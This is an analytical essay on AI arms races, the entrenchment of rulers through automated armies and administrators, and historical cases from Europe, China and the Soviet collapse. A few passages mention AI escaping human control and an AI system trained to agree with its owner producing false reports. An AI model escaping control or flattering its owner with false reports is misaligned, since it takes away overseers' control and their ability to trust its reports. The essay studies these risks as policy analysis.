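### Games and exercises

The same disagreement about what leaders believe appears in the formal work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first.

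Suppose, for illustration, that the first country to build AGI gains 10 and the second gains 2. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects to gain 6. If only one accelerates, it always gets there first. Acceleration by either country makes AGI more dangerous, and both suffer the harm. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Harm from acceleration | Its choice | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
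|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Normal pace | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | Normal pace | 6 | −3 |
| 5 | Accelerate | 5 | 1 |

If the harm is 3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 instead of 6. If the harm is 5, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues likewise found, more generally, that a large first-mover advantage leads to racing, and that greater perceived danger makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it.

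In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the real situation resembles the second case, which they called a trust dilemma. They reasoned that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, racing for it also risks a great-power war and a loss of control, so the assumption that makes it seem worth racing for also makes the race look suicidal. How much harm leaders expect from the race therefore determines whether a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma describes it better.

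*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation gave the highest growth, but sabotage was each side's best choice whatever the other did. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the competition worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root added accumulating dangers, such as misuse and AI that escapes control. It is surprising that repeated rounds made the competition worse. The commitment problem may explain this, since a loser that falls far enough behind cannot punish the winner in later rounds.

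Exercises with people suggest how officials might form these beliefs. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first received intelligence reports that China's leaders had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

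The players had to judge technical claims they could not easily check. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously, including ones that could destabilise relations with China. They also recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

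The result comes from just six runs, and the participants played only the American side. It still matters for entrenched powers, because a ruler served by loyal AI would have fewer such procedures to bypass.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree, in the RAND collection, about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps argued that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Brundage thought that speed leads companies and states to cut corners. For a declining power, the formula also suggests that speed is dangerous, since a faster shift leaves less time for concessions. Openness would still help by reducing the bluffing that Fearon identified.

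### The risk of losing control

Rendall and colleagues named three risks for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. They considered the third the worst and the least familiar. A race leaves less time to make AI follow its owners' intentions, and it favours whoever is least careful. Entrenched rulers would have a particular reason to worry, because rushing out new systems to keep up would risk the loyalty of their army and police.

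The risk that a rival will lose control of its AI also gives a lagging power a reason to attack, even if it believes the rival's promises, because that AI might threaten everyone. But fear of losing control could also lead rivals to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues doubted that a full race had begun, since they saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear Chinese bid for superintelligence. They warned that American talk of a race could start one, and recommended that rivals share safety research, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Among entrenched powers, sharing a reliable way to keep AI loyal to its owner would also help every rival ruler stay in power.

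## Does rivalry between states restrain rulers at home?

Entrenched powers might compete for centuries without any conquering another. Their rivalry could still restrain rulers if it pushed them to treat their own people better. Many historians believe rivalry had this effect in Europe. An opposing tradition, almost as old, holds that foreign danger makes rulers harsher.

### Why division may have helped Europeans

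Edward Gibbon argued in the first volume of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776) that Europe's division into many states restrained its rulers. A Roman emperor's enemies had nowhere to flee, because the empire covered most of the world they knew. A tyrant in eighteenth-century Europe had to consider his neighbours' opinions and armies, and his victims could find refuge across a border. David Hume had written in 1742 that small states help learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power" (quoted by Walter Scheidel). Immanuel Kant argued in 1786 that the danger of war moderated despotism, because a state needed wealth to be powerful and only people with some freedom would produce it. He thought the Chinese had lost their freedom because their country had no powerful enemy.

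Eric Jones's *The European Miracle* (1981) and Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) used Europe's political divisions to explain why modern economic growth began there. Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, argues that Europe prospered because nobody rebuilt anything like the Roman Empire. Koyama, in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, summarises this as a claim that the absence of such an empire was necessary for Europe's prosperity, which leaves room for other causes.

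The thesis combines several mechanisms, and AI might affect each differently. The most important is that rulers depended on their subjects for taxes, loans, soldiers and skills. Edward I of England, for example, summoned parliaments in the 1290s largely because he needed taxes for his wars.

People and money could also leave. According to the Cato Institute's review of Scheidel's book, traders could choose among routes, which pushed down tolls. But emigration did not always restrain the ruler who caused it. Louis XIV kept his 1685 ban on Protestantism even after roughly 200,000 Protestants left France, including many skilled workers who went to the Dutch Republic, England and Brandenburg.

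Military defeat sometimes led rulers to change bad policies. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon destroyed its army, and Russia did so in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War.

Finally, no single authority could ban an idea throughout Europe. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, but a Dutch printer published his last major book in 1638. Scheidel thinks Europe's political division helped new ideas mainly by keeping their opponents from coordinating.

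### Why Europe stayed divided

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) studies where these divisions came from by simulating the growth of states. The economists divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner, and made every hexagon an independent state in 1000 BC. In each five-year period, neighbouring hexagons might fight, and fertile ones were more likely to. The state with more productive land was more likely to win and annex the disputed hexagon. Rugged ground and extreme temperatures made a stalemate more likely, and border areas could break away.

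They ran the simulation 30 times up to AD 1500 and measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of a region's territory. The index is 1 if one state holds everything and 0.2 if five equal states divide it. China's index passed 0.5 after about 300 periods and approached 1 by the end, while Europe's stayed around 0.2. When they removed the sea, mountains and climate as obstacles, Europe reached a similar level of unity to China's, but a few centuries later. The two regions unified at about the same pace only when they also made the land equally productive everywhere.

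*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) links political unity and division to the direction of military threats. It models a continent as a line along which each state's military strength fades with distance from its capital. A severe threat at one end favours a single empire with its capital near that frontier, whereas threats from several sides favour several states, each defending its own part. China's main danger was the nomads of the northern steppe, and its capital was at Chang'an or Beijing, both near that frontier, for 84% of the time that China was unified. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslim armies from the south.

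The statistical test of the argument covers about two thousand years of Chinese history, divided into decades. An extra nomadic attack made unity slightly less likely in the same decade, but each additional attack per decade raised the long-run probability of unity by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. Comparable data do not exist for Europe, so the European half of the argument rests on narrative history.

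Both papers explain why Europe stayed divided, but they don't show that division restrained its rulers. Tax figures collected by Ko and colleagues suggest that rivalry led rulers to tax more heavily. In 1750, taxes per person averaged 27% of a bare subsistence income in European states, compared with 6% in China. If Europeans gained from rivalry, it was partly by getting a say in these much heavier taxes.

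### When war led rulers to bargain

Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, asked when war led to people having a say in government. They counted 856 land conflicts in Europe and 1,468 in China between 1000 and 1799. Most of Europe's were battles or sieges between rival states, but more than 65% of China's were rebellions and civil wars. Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average during this period, and China had 1.5.

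They explained the difference with a bargaining game. A ruler needs revenue from a wealthy elite, and the elite can ask for political rights in return. Let *l* be the elite's value to the ruler if it stays, and *p* the cost to the ruler of granting the rights. If the elite can move to another state, refusing its demand drives it away, so the ruler gives in whenever *l* is greater than *p*. If it has nowhere to go, it stays even after a refusal, so the ruler has no reason to give in.

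European elites could leave, and rulers with enemies on several sides valued them highly. Chinese elites mostly owned land inside a vast empire. When the Qing emperor asked the local gentry for money during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, they gave it in return for more school places that could lead their sons into the civil service, rather than a share in government.

Dincecco and Wang also compared revenue. In the 1780s it was about 15 grams of gold per person in the Dutch Republic and 11 in England, both of which had representative institutions, but less than half a gram in China. They argued that taxpayers pay more when they can influence how the state spends the money. But these countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of representation. It also treats China as a case where a European development failed to happen. *Why Didn't China Give Birth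 to Democracy?*, published by The Scholar's Stage, objected that categories drawn from Western history can fit China badly.

Even in Europe, war had mixed effects on rulers' power. Kenkel and Paine (2023), in *A Theory of External Wars and European Parliaments*, noted that monarchs sometimes granted parliamentary rights in return for war revenue, but that at other times threats of war strengthened rulers over the elites or broke states apart. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2024), in *Window of Opportunity*, found that monarchs set up parliaments only after they had fostered self-governing towns, and that war predicted new parliaments only from then on. Taxpayers seem to have needed their own organisation before they could make use of a ruler's need for money.

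### The garrison state

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 8 (1787) that rivalry between states would destroy liberty. He warned that if the American union broke up, the separate states would come to resemble those of continental Europe. Constant danger would lead them to keep standing armies, and war would strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature. Frightened people would become "willing to run the risk of being less free". He thought Britain had escaped this because the sea protected it, so it needed only a small army at home.

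The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that pressure on a state's borders shaped its constitution, and that land powers under heavy pressure tended towards absolute rule. An army can collect taxes or break up a protest more easily than a navy can. In the 1650s the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia built a standing army for his wars, then kept it and levied taxes that his assemblies had not approved.

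The American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a modern version, the "garrison state", in 1941. He feared that permanent danger would bring specialists in violence to power in place of businessmen and politicians. Because bombers endangered civilians as well as soldiers, such rulers would have to organise everyone for war. They would make work compulsory, keep up morale with propaganda, and use war scares to persuade people to consume less.

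More recent research has examined how threats centralise power. *Outside-In* (Gibler, 2010) argued that danger to the state gives even the opposition a reason to support the leader, who can use this support to remove institutions that can block decisions. Threats to territory are especially powerful because people fear for their homes and the state needs a large land army, which can also repress them in peacetime. *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war* (Gibler and Miller, 2014) argued that a frightened public usually pays for such armies willingly. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* (Karreth, Tir and Gibler) used the same reasoning to explain why some democracies collapse. *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion* (Weeks, 2014) argued that threats are more likely to make people favour order over freedom in non-democracies, where leaders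 can exaggerate threats more easily.

External threats can both increase and reduce repression within one country. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, studied political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and state killings in developing countries from 1980 to 2016. They combined several signs of danger, including rivalries, territorial claims and neighbours' military spending, into one measure of threat. A rise of one standard deviation in threat directly increased repression by 14% of a standard deviation. Threats also led governments to strengthen their ability to raise revenue, which reduced repression, but by much less, so the overall effect was more repression. Their method assumes that the ability to raise revenue does not affect how threatened a state is, which is doubtful because weak states attract attacks.

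Hamilton and Gibbon were partly describing different conditions. Rivalry tended to help the population where wealth was mobile, taxpayers were already organised, and defence depended on ships or borrowed money. It tended to help the ruler where wealth was in land, the enemy was just across the border, and defence depended on a large army at home. England and Prussia belonged to the same system of competing states, so competition alone cannot explain why one became a parliamentary state and the other an absolute monarchy. The Warring States of ancient China competed at least as fiercely, and Qin conquered the others after giving its farmers land and subjecting them to near-total control.

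### If the ruler no longer needs the people

AI could end rulers' dependence on taxpayers and soldiers, which gave those groups their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served people's interests partly because they needed their labour, taxes and cooperation, and that AI would weaken this connection even without a coup. In rich countries today, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. In an automated economy, a state could raise as much or more by taxing or owning data centres and factories.

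Dincecco and Wang's game shows what AI would change, though they did not write about AI. In the table, the people who might leave are worth either 10 or 1 to the ruler. Each payoff counts only what the ruler gains from those people, minus 3 if the ruler grants political rights.

| Situation | Value if they stay | Can they leave? | Payoff from granting rights | Payoff from refusing | Ruler's choice |
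|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided Europe | 10 | Yes | 7 | 0 | Grants rights |
| United China | 10 | No | 7 | 10 | Refuses |
| Entrenched power, open borders | 1 | Yes | −2 | 0 | Refuses |
| Entrenched power, closed borders | 1 | No | −2 | 1 | Refuses |

The ruler of an entrenched power refuses to grant people rights whether or not they can leave, because the ruler would lose more by granting the rights than by letting the people go. Fiercer rivalry would not change this, since a ruler in greater danger would want more chips, power stations and robots rather than more taxpayers. Automated armies would also weaken Levine and Modica's inclusive societies, which relied on the commercial elite to help defend them.

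Some people would keep their influence longer, such as the engineers who maintain the AI systems and the owners of computing power. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a government that needed it for a contest with China would have to bargain with them. The companies might win generous terms for themselves, but the population would benefit only if the companies needed the public, for example as customers. A ruler with a loyal automated army could also eventually seize the data centres.

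Oil states offer a rough precedent, because their rulers have long lived on revenue that needs few workers. Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament in 1986. Iraq occupied the country in August 1990, and in October the exiled ruling family met the opposition in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution in return for the opposition's loyalty. Elections followed in 1992. Rivalry produced this concession only because the family had lost its territory and needed its subjects and foreign allies to get it back. The current emir suspended parliament again in 2024, when he faced no comparable danger.

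Rivalry might also discourage rulers from spending on the population. Suppose an automated economy grows by 30% a year if it reinvests all its output. If its ruler always spends a fifth of output on the population, growth falls to 24%, and a rival that began at the same size and reinvested everything would be about 60% larger after ten years. If the ruler instead keeps spending at its initial amount, enough to maintain the population's original standard of living, the rival's lead never exceeds 25%. Competition would therefore give rulers a strong reason not to share the gains from growth, but a much weaker reason to let people become poorer than they were.

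People would still matter to an entrenched ruler as a possible danger, since foreign-backed rebels or saboteurs might be one of the few remaining threats. The ruler could respond by keeping people content or by watching them more closely. Either would probably be affordable in a rich automated economy, so the choice could depend on the ruler's own preferences. If the ruler did both, people might live comfortably without any power to object.

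The garrison-state argument would also be weaker. Lasswell's rulers needed propaganda and war scares to get people to work and fight, and Gibler's leaders needed the opposition's support. An entrenched ruler would need neither. Artabe and colleagues pointed out that some abuses happen because governments cannot control badly paid police. Obedient AI police would not commit abuses their ruler had forbidden, but they would carry out any the ruler ordered. Foreign danger would then affect ordinary people mainly through the fear of spies and saboteurs, which would probably lead to more surveillance.

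### Leaving, losing and learning from abroad

The right to leave would be worth less to people whose work had little value. Brandenburg took in French Protestants because it wanted their skills, but an entrenched power would gain hardly anything from foreign workers and might turn them away. Having more than one state would still greatly benefit anyone who could escape a tyrant and be let in by a more tolerable ruler, even if rivalry made no ruler behave better.

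States would still risk defeat if their policies made them weak. This threat is probably the most durable of Europe's mechanisms for restraining rulers, but it helped the population only when treating people better made the state stronger. Prussia freed its serfs because its reformers wanted more productive farmers and more willing soldiers. A ruler who lost a war between automated armies would conclude that they needed better AI. Weakness is also a disadvantage only relative to rivals, so a harmful policy that every great power adopted would put none of them at a disadvantage.

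A division among a few powers would also protect ideas less well than Europe's did. If each ruler independently had a 90% chance of banning an idea, three rulers would all ban it 73% of the time, while 85 rulers would all do so about 0.01% of the time. Real bans are not independent, and entrenched rulers might dislike many of the same ideas, particularly any that questioned their right to rule. Europeans also shared languages, universities and a book trade, which carried banned arguments back into the countries that had banned them. AI censors could read every message that crossed a border, so an idea that survived under one ruler might never reach the subjects of another.

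### What rivals would still need

Competition between states would still reward trade, accurate information and sound policy, and a power that neglected them would probably fall behind. But a ruler could secure all three without giving ordinary people much.

Trade requires a ruler to keep promises to foreign partners. In 1980 China began to open special economic zones such as Shenzhen, which offered foreign investors favourable terms unavailable in the rest of the country. Trading partners can also demand better treatment of workers. A 2021 American law bars goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour. But the legislators who passed it answered to voters. If every great power's ruler were entrenched, such pressure would depend on one ruler caring about another's subjects, or pretending to for advantage.

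The need for accurate information has traditionally been a stronger argument for freedom, because frightened officials tell rulers what they want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state kept taking grain while tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. China was by then on bad terms with both superpowers, but that rivalry did not prevent the famine. AI could measure harvests from satellites and give the ruler accurate reports without a free press, although a system trained to agree with its owner might produce false reports like the officials'. A ruler with capable rivals would have good reason to avoid a system like that.

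Rulers who received honest reports and feared falling behind would be less likely to cause a famine by accident or wreck their economies for an ideology. Rivalry might therefore still protect people from incompetence, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate cruelty that did not weaken the state. It might restrain rulers more if science or good policy needed free public debate even when AI did the thinking. That could be true, since rulers and their AI systems may share blind spots that only outsiders would notice. But a ruler could also run AI systems with different views and keep the debate private.

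Timing also matters, because rivalry could still push rulers to make concessions while they need workers, soldiers and private companies, and states are likely to automate some kinds of work long before others. A concession made then would last only if people outside the ruler's circle kept some control over the automated forces. Otherwise the ruler could withdraw it once the need had passed. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power in France, the king of Prussia promised his subjects a national representative assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the following month, and the king never called the assembly.

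## How did the Cold War order end without a great-power war?

For more than forty years after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the world's two great powers. By the 1960s each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and Waltz thought a balance between two such powers was the most stable kind. Yet between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe, its Communist Party lost power, and the country broke up into fifteen states. No foreign army took part, and the collapse is the best evidence that rivalry between nuclear powers can help bring down a regime without a war.

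### A slowing economy with heavy burdens

The Soviet economy grew fast in the 1950s and then more slowly for decades. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy* put average growth at 4% a year between 1969 and 1975 and 2% between 1975 and 1985. All estimates of Soviet growth are uncertain, because official statistics exaggerated output and many economists thought that even the CIA's lower estimates were too high. The CIA and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin both estimated average growth of 3.8% a year for 1950 to 1987, but Khanin counted a narrower range of output and thought growth had nearly stopped by the early 1980s.

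Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. The state kept adding machinery, but each addition raised output by less than the one before.

Soviet leaders compared themselves above all with the United States. By the CIA's estimate, which was probably too high, Soviet output peaked at 57% of America's in 1970. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, calculated that the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy in the decade before 1985. Britain's growth had lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, and that was enough to alarm British politicians. Britain could hope that Germany's gains would worry other countries too, but in a bipolar world the Soviet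 Union's relative losses were gains for the United States and its allies.

Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defence spending at 15–20% of GDP in the early 1980s, when the American share was about 5–6%. The range reflects different methods. If the CIA's 15% used an output estimate that was 25% too high, the true share was nearly 19%. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence spending contributed to the Soviet economic slowdown, but only modestly. The military burden therefore explains why Soviet leaders wanted a cheaper foreign policy better than it explains why growth fell.

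The Soviet Union's allies added to its costs. It sent energy and raw materials to Eastern Europe in return for goods that would have sold badly elsewhere. After the Polish government crushed the Solidarity trade union in 1981, Moscow also financed large loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. Meanwhile, the technological gap with the United States was widening. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, while American factories made more than 8 million.

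### From retrenchment to reform

The Soviet leadership began to cut its commitments before a reformer took charge. In 1980–81 it privately ruled out an invasion of Poland. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, as leader.

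Brooks and Wohlforth found that Gorbachev at first planned to increase military spending, escalated the war in Afghanistan and sent more arms to allies in poorer countries. He expected faster growth to pay for all this, but according to their figures it did not come.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | −12% | −13% |
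| Budget deficit, share of GDP | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Government's internal debt, share of GDP | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% | 55% | no figure |

A good harvest explains Soviet growth in 1986. The size of the later collapse is uncertain, and Angus Maddison's widely used series shows a fall of only about 2% in 1990. But the deficit had grown sharply before output fell, so Gorbachev's own policies partly caused the crisis.

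China had shown that a Communist government could raise growth by freeing farmers and factories from central planning. Guriev's *Gorbachev vs. Deng* reviews the historian Chris Miller's argument that Gorbachev understood these reforms well and tried to copy them, but that the farm and industrial lobbies blocked him. Gorbachev turned to political change partly to get around such resistance. He loosened censorship, held competitive elections to a new parliament in March 1989, and a year later gave up the party's constitutional monopoly on power.

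### From Warsaw to Moscow

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men and that every nation should be free to choose its own system. Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections in June 1989, and Hungary opened its border with Austria. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and the more than 300,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

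Gorbachev had not planned to lose Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, judged that the Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, would gladly have kept their position there if citizens had not organised against the local regimes. But the leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice as much to keep it.

Gorbachev was less restrained at home, though he never used force for long. Soviet troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in 1989, more than 100 in Baku in 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. Meanwhile the elected leaders of the Soviet republics, above all Boris Yeltsin in Russia, claimed control of the Union's taxes and laws. In August 1991 hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. About 90% of Ukraine's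 voters chose independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

### Why the Soviet Union did not fight

Declining powers sometimes start preventive wars, but the Soviet Union declined slowly and a nuclear war would have been ruinous. In the model of preventive war described earlier, suppose that a war would destroy nine-tenths of everything and that decline would lower a ruler's chance of winning from 50% to 45% over ten years. The ruler would start the war only if the years after the shift mattered 190 times as much as the years before it. Even a ruler with a 1% yearly risk of losing power would value the later years only about nine times as much.

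Nuclear weapons also made retreat safer. A state that gives up its buffer of allies normally exposes itself to invasion, but nobody was going to invade the Soviet Union when it had tens of thousands of warheads. Brooks and Wohlforth treated this as a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier to accept, rather than as its cause. Craig argued that nuclear weapons have to be central to any explanation in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* (2012). The two views are compatible if the question is why there was no war. The arsenal had existed through decades of rivalry, so it did not cause the retreat, but it made retreating much less frightening.

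The peaceful end of the Cold War is reassuring only about slow decline. A power that expected a rival's AI to disarm it within a few years would lack the margin of safety that Gorbachev had.

### Was it decline or Gorbachev?

Scholars disagree mainly about whether another leader would have responded to decline in the same way. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that decline narrowed the choices so much that retrenchment was the most likely outcome. They cite Politburo records from 1980 onwards, which contain frequent worries about relative power, and the fact that Gorbachev's policies became radical only once the economy worsened in 1988. They also note that many conservative officials with no sympathy for Western ideas agreed that the military and the allies cost too much, and that opponents of particular concessions never proposed a general alternative.

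English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that Brooks and Wohlforth gave too little credit to the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. He accepted that economic decline was necessary for reform but thought it far from sufficient. He argued that much of the old leadership was corrupt and would have muddled through indefinitely, while the new thinkers acted from ideals as well as need. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that they had claimed only that decline made retrenchment probable, and objected that English never estimated how probable the alternatives were.

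Both sides are partly right, because they are partly explaining different events. Decline explains smaller armies and cheaper commitments well. It explains free elections and an uncensored press much less well, since these saved no money and other declining dictatorships have avoided them. In *Soviet Fates and Lost Alternatives*, Cohen goes further and argues that the Soviet Union could have been reformed and its breakup avoided.

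Another popular explanation, which the historian Sarah Paine described in a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that Ronald Reagan's military build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union. The build-up probably made an existing problem look more hopeless. The Soviet military burden was heavy before Reagan took office, and Brezhnev and his two successors had already capped the growth of military spending. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Suri concluded in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that a persuasive account needs both the leaders, especially Reagan and Gorbachev, and the economic and social changes they faced.

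### Officials who stopped obeying

Decline and new ideas don't fully explain how a state with millions of soldiers, policemen and party members fell apart so fast. The historian Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted* (2001) argues that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable, and that Gorbachev unknowingly dismantled what held it together. The Union was formally a federation whose republics could leave, but the party's central apparatus gave orders to officials everywhere. In 1988 Gorbachev cut the apparatus back so that it could not block reform, which left the republics and ministries with no one above them whom they had to obey.

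Many Soviet officials looked after themselves. Factory managers moved state assets into private firms, and republican party bosses became nationalists. Steven Solnick's *Stealing the State* (1998) compares this to a bank run, because each official grabbed what he could when others were doing the same.

The American diplomat George Kennan had described this weakness four decades earlier in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947). He observed that the party had destroyed every independent organisation, even local government. If anything ever broke the party's unity, he wrote, the Soviet Union might change overnight from one of the strongest countries to one of the weakest. He recommended containing Soviet expansion patiently until the strain led to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

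Kennan was right about how the end would come, but less precise about when and why. He asked readers to imagine containment lasting ten to fifteen years, and it took more than forty. He expected the Soviet system to be in most danger when Stalin's power passed to someone else, yet the party survived Stalin's death in 1953 and four more changes of leader before the reforms that brought it down. He predicted that Soviet power would either break up or mellow, so almost any outcome except lasting success would have fitted his forecast. But he saw that a rival could wait for change inside a state it could not safely attack.

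### What rulers saw abroad

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that new leaders softened their regimes because they had learned how much better off freer countries were. Gorbachev fits this account. He travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and Canada in 1983, and later recalled wondering why people there lived so much better than Soviet citizens. Yeltsin described a similar shock after visiting a Houston supermarket in 1989.

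Soviet leaders had seen Western wealth long before the 1980s. Nikita Khrushchev toured the United States in 1959 and came home still confident that communism would overtake it. The Soviet economy was then catching up, so American wealth looked like a target. By the 1980s the Soviet economy was in decline, and that wealth looked like proof that communism had failed. Comparison with the West seems to have weakened Soviet leaders' faith in their system only after this decline.

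In a blog post, Caplan (2010) put more weight on the will to kill. He argued that the Soviet elite was most secure when it behaved worst, under Stalin, and that the regime fell because Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough. A massacre would not have repaired the economy, but a regime can stay in power over a poor country. The argument is harder to apply to 1991, when the coup plotters were willing to use force but others were not. Officials who doubt that a regime will last may not carry out ruthless orders.

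### Communist parties that survived

China, North Korea and Cuba show that decline need not end in collapse. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993 after it lost Soviet support. North Korea suffered a famine in the mid-1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps far more. Both regimes survived shocks much worse than anything the Soviet Union faced in 1985.

China was growing rather than declining, so its case is a test of a different claim, that Communist regimes had to fall once their people demanded change. On the night of 3–4 June 1989, hours before Poland voted, Chinese troops killed at least several hundred people in Beijing. By the summer of 1991, according to a report in The New York Review of Books, the demonstrators were in prison, silent or abroad, and the party had grown to more than fifty million members.

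These governments kept control of their officials and were ready to shoot. Family rule may also have helped in North Korea. One contributor to a discussion on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggested that dictators eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves and so leave milder successors, while a dynasty can train an equally brutal heir. Another contributor doubted this, and one dynasty is too little evidence to settle the question.

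The communist governments that survived also differed from the Soviet Union in ways unrelated to ruthlessness. None had to sustain one side of a worldwide rivalry. Cuba and North Korea had no republics that could leave. Han Chinese made up more than 90% of China's population, while Russians were only about half of the Soviet Union's. Decline may also be more dangerous for the rulers of a great power than for those of a small state, because more people expect a great power's rulers to win.

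### Which links AI would cut

The Cold War ended after growth slowed, leaders noticed and responded with retrenchment and reform, and then officials became disloyal and police refused to shoot. AI-based entrenchment would mostly affect the later steps.

AI entrenchment would almost eliminate police disloyalty. Automated forces would have cleared the streets of Leipzig if their commanders had ordered it. In the August 1991 coup, though, the result would have depended on whose orders the machines obeyed. Forces loyal to Gorbachev personally would have ignored the plotters, and might have saved both his office and the Union. Entrenchment protects whoever is in command, and that could be a reformer. But it would not have made Gorbachev more willing to give an order to kill.

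AI entrenchment would also prevent most defection by officials. AI administrators would have no reason to sell state factories to themselves, and an automated tax system need not send revenue to a rebellious republic. Obedient administrators would help a ruler even before a crisis. Gorbachev weakened the party machine because its officials obstructed his economic reforms. A ruler whose officials carried out every order could have imposed those reforms without loosening political control, as Deng Xiaoping did in China.

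AI would give governments much stronger control over what their people learn about foreign countries. Many East Germans watched West German television every evening, and their government had largely given up trying to stop them. AI censorship could prevent such viewing. But a ruler and any heirs would still have to follow what rival powers were doing, and they might reform if the more successful rivals were also freer.

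AI might weaken the first link, slow growth. It could find waste that Soviet planners missed, and robots could relieve the shortage of workers that made new machinery less productive. But planning was only part of the problem. Brooks and Wohlforth stressed that from the late 1970s Western companies increasingly developed technology together and spread production across many countries, while the Soviet bloc had to make nearly everything itself. An entrenched power cut off from trade with its rivals could fall behind for the same reason, even if it planned well.

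AI would not end relative decline, and rulers with honest AI advisers would notice it sooner. They would probably respond as the Soviet leadership did before 1989, by giving up costly commitments and seeking calmer relations with the stronger power. Rivalry might have pushed an entrenched Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan, cut its army and sign the same arms treaties, while the party stayed in charge. It would have remained a great power, though a weaker one.

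### What one case can show

The Soviet Union lost its allies, its ruling party and much of its territory while it had a secure nuclear arsenal and its rivals stayed at peace with it. Its weapons protected it only from outsiders, so this one case is enough to refute the idea that nuclear weapons make a bipolar order permanent.

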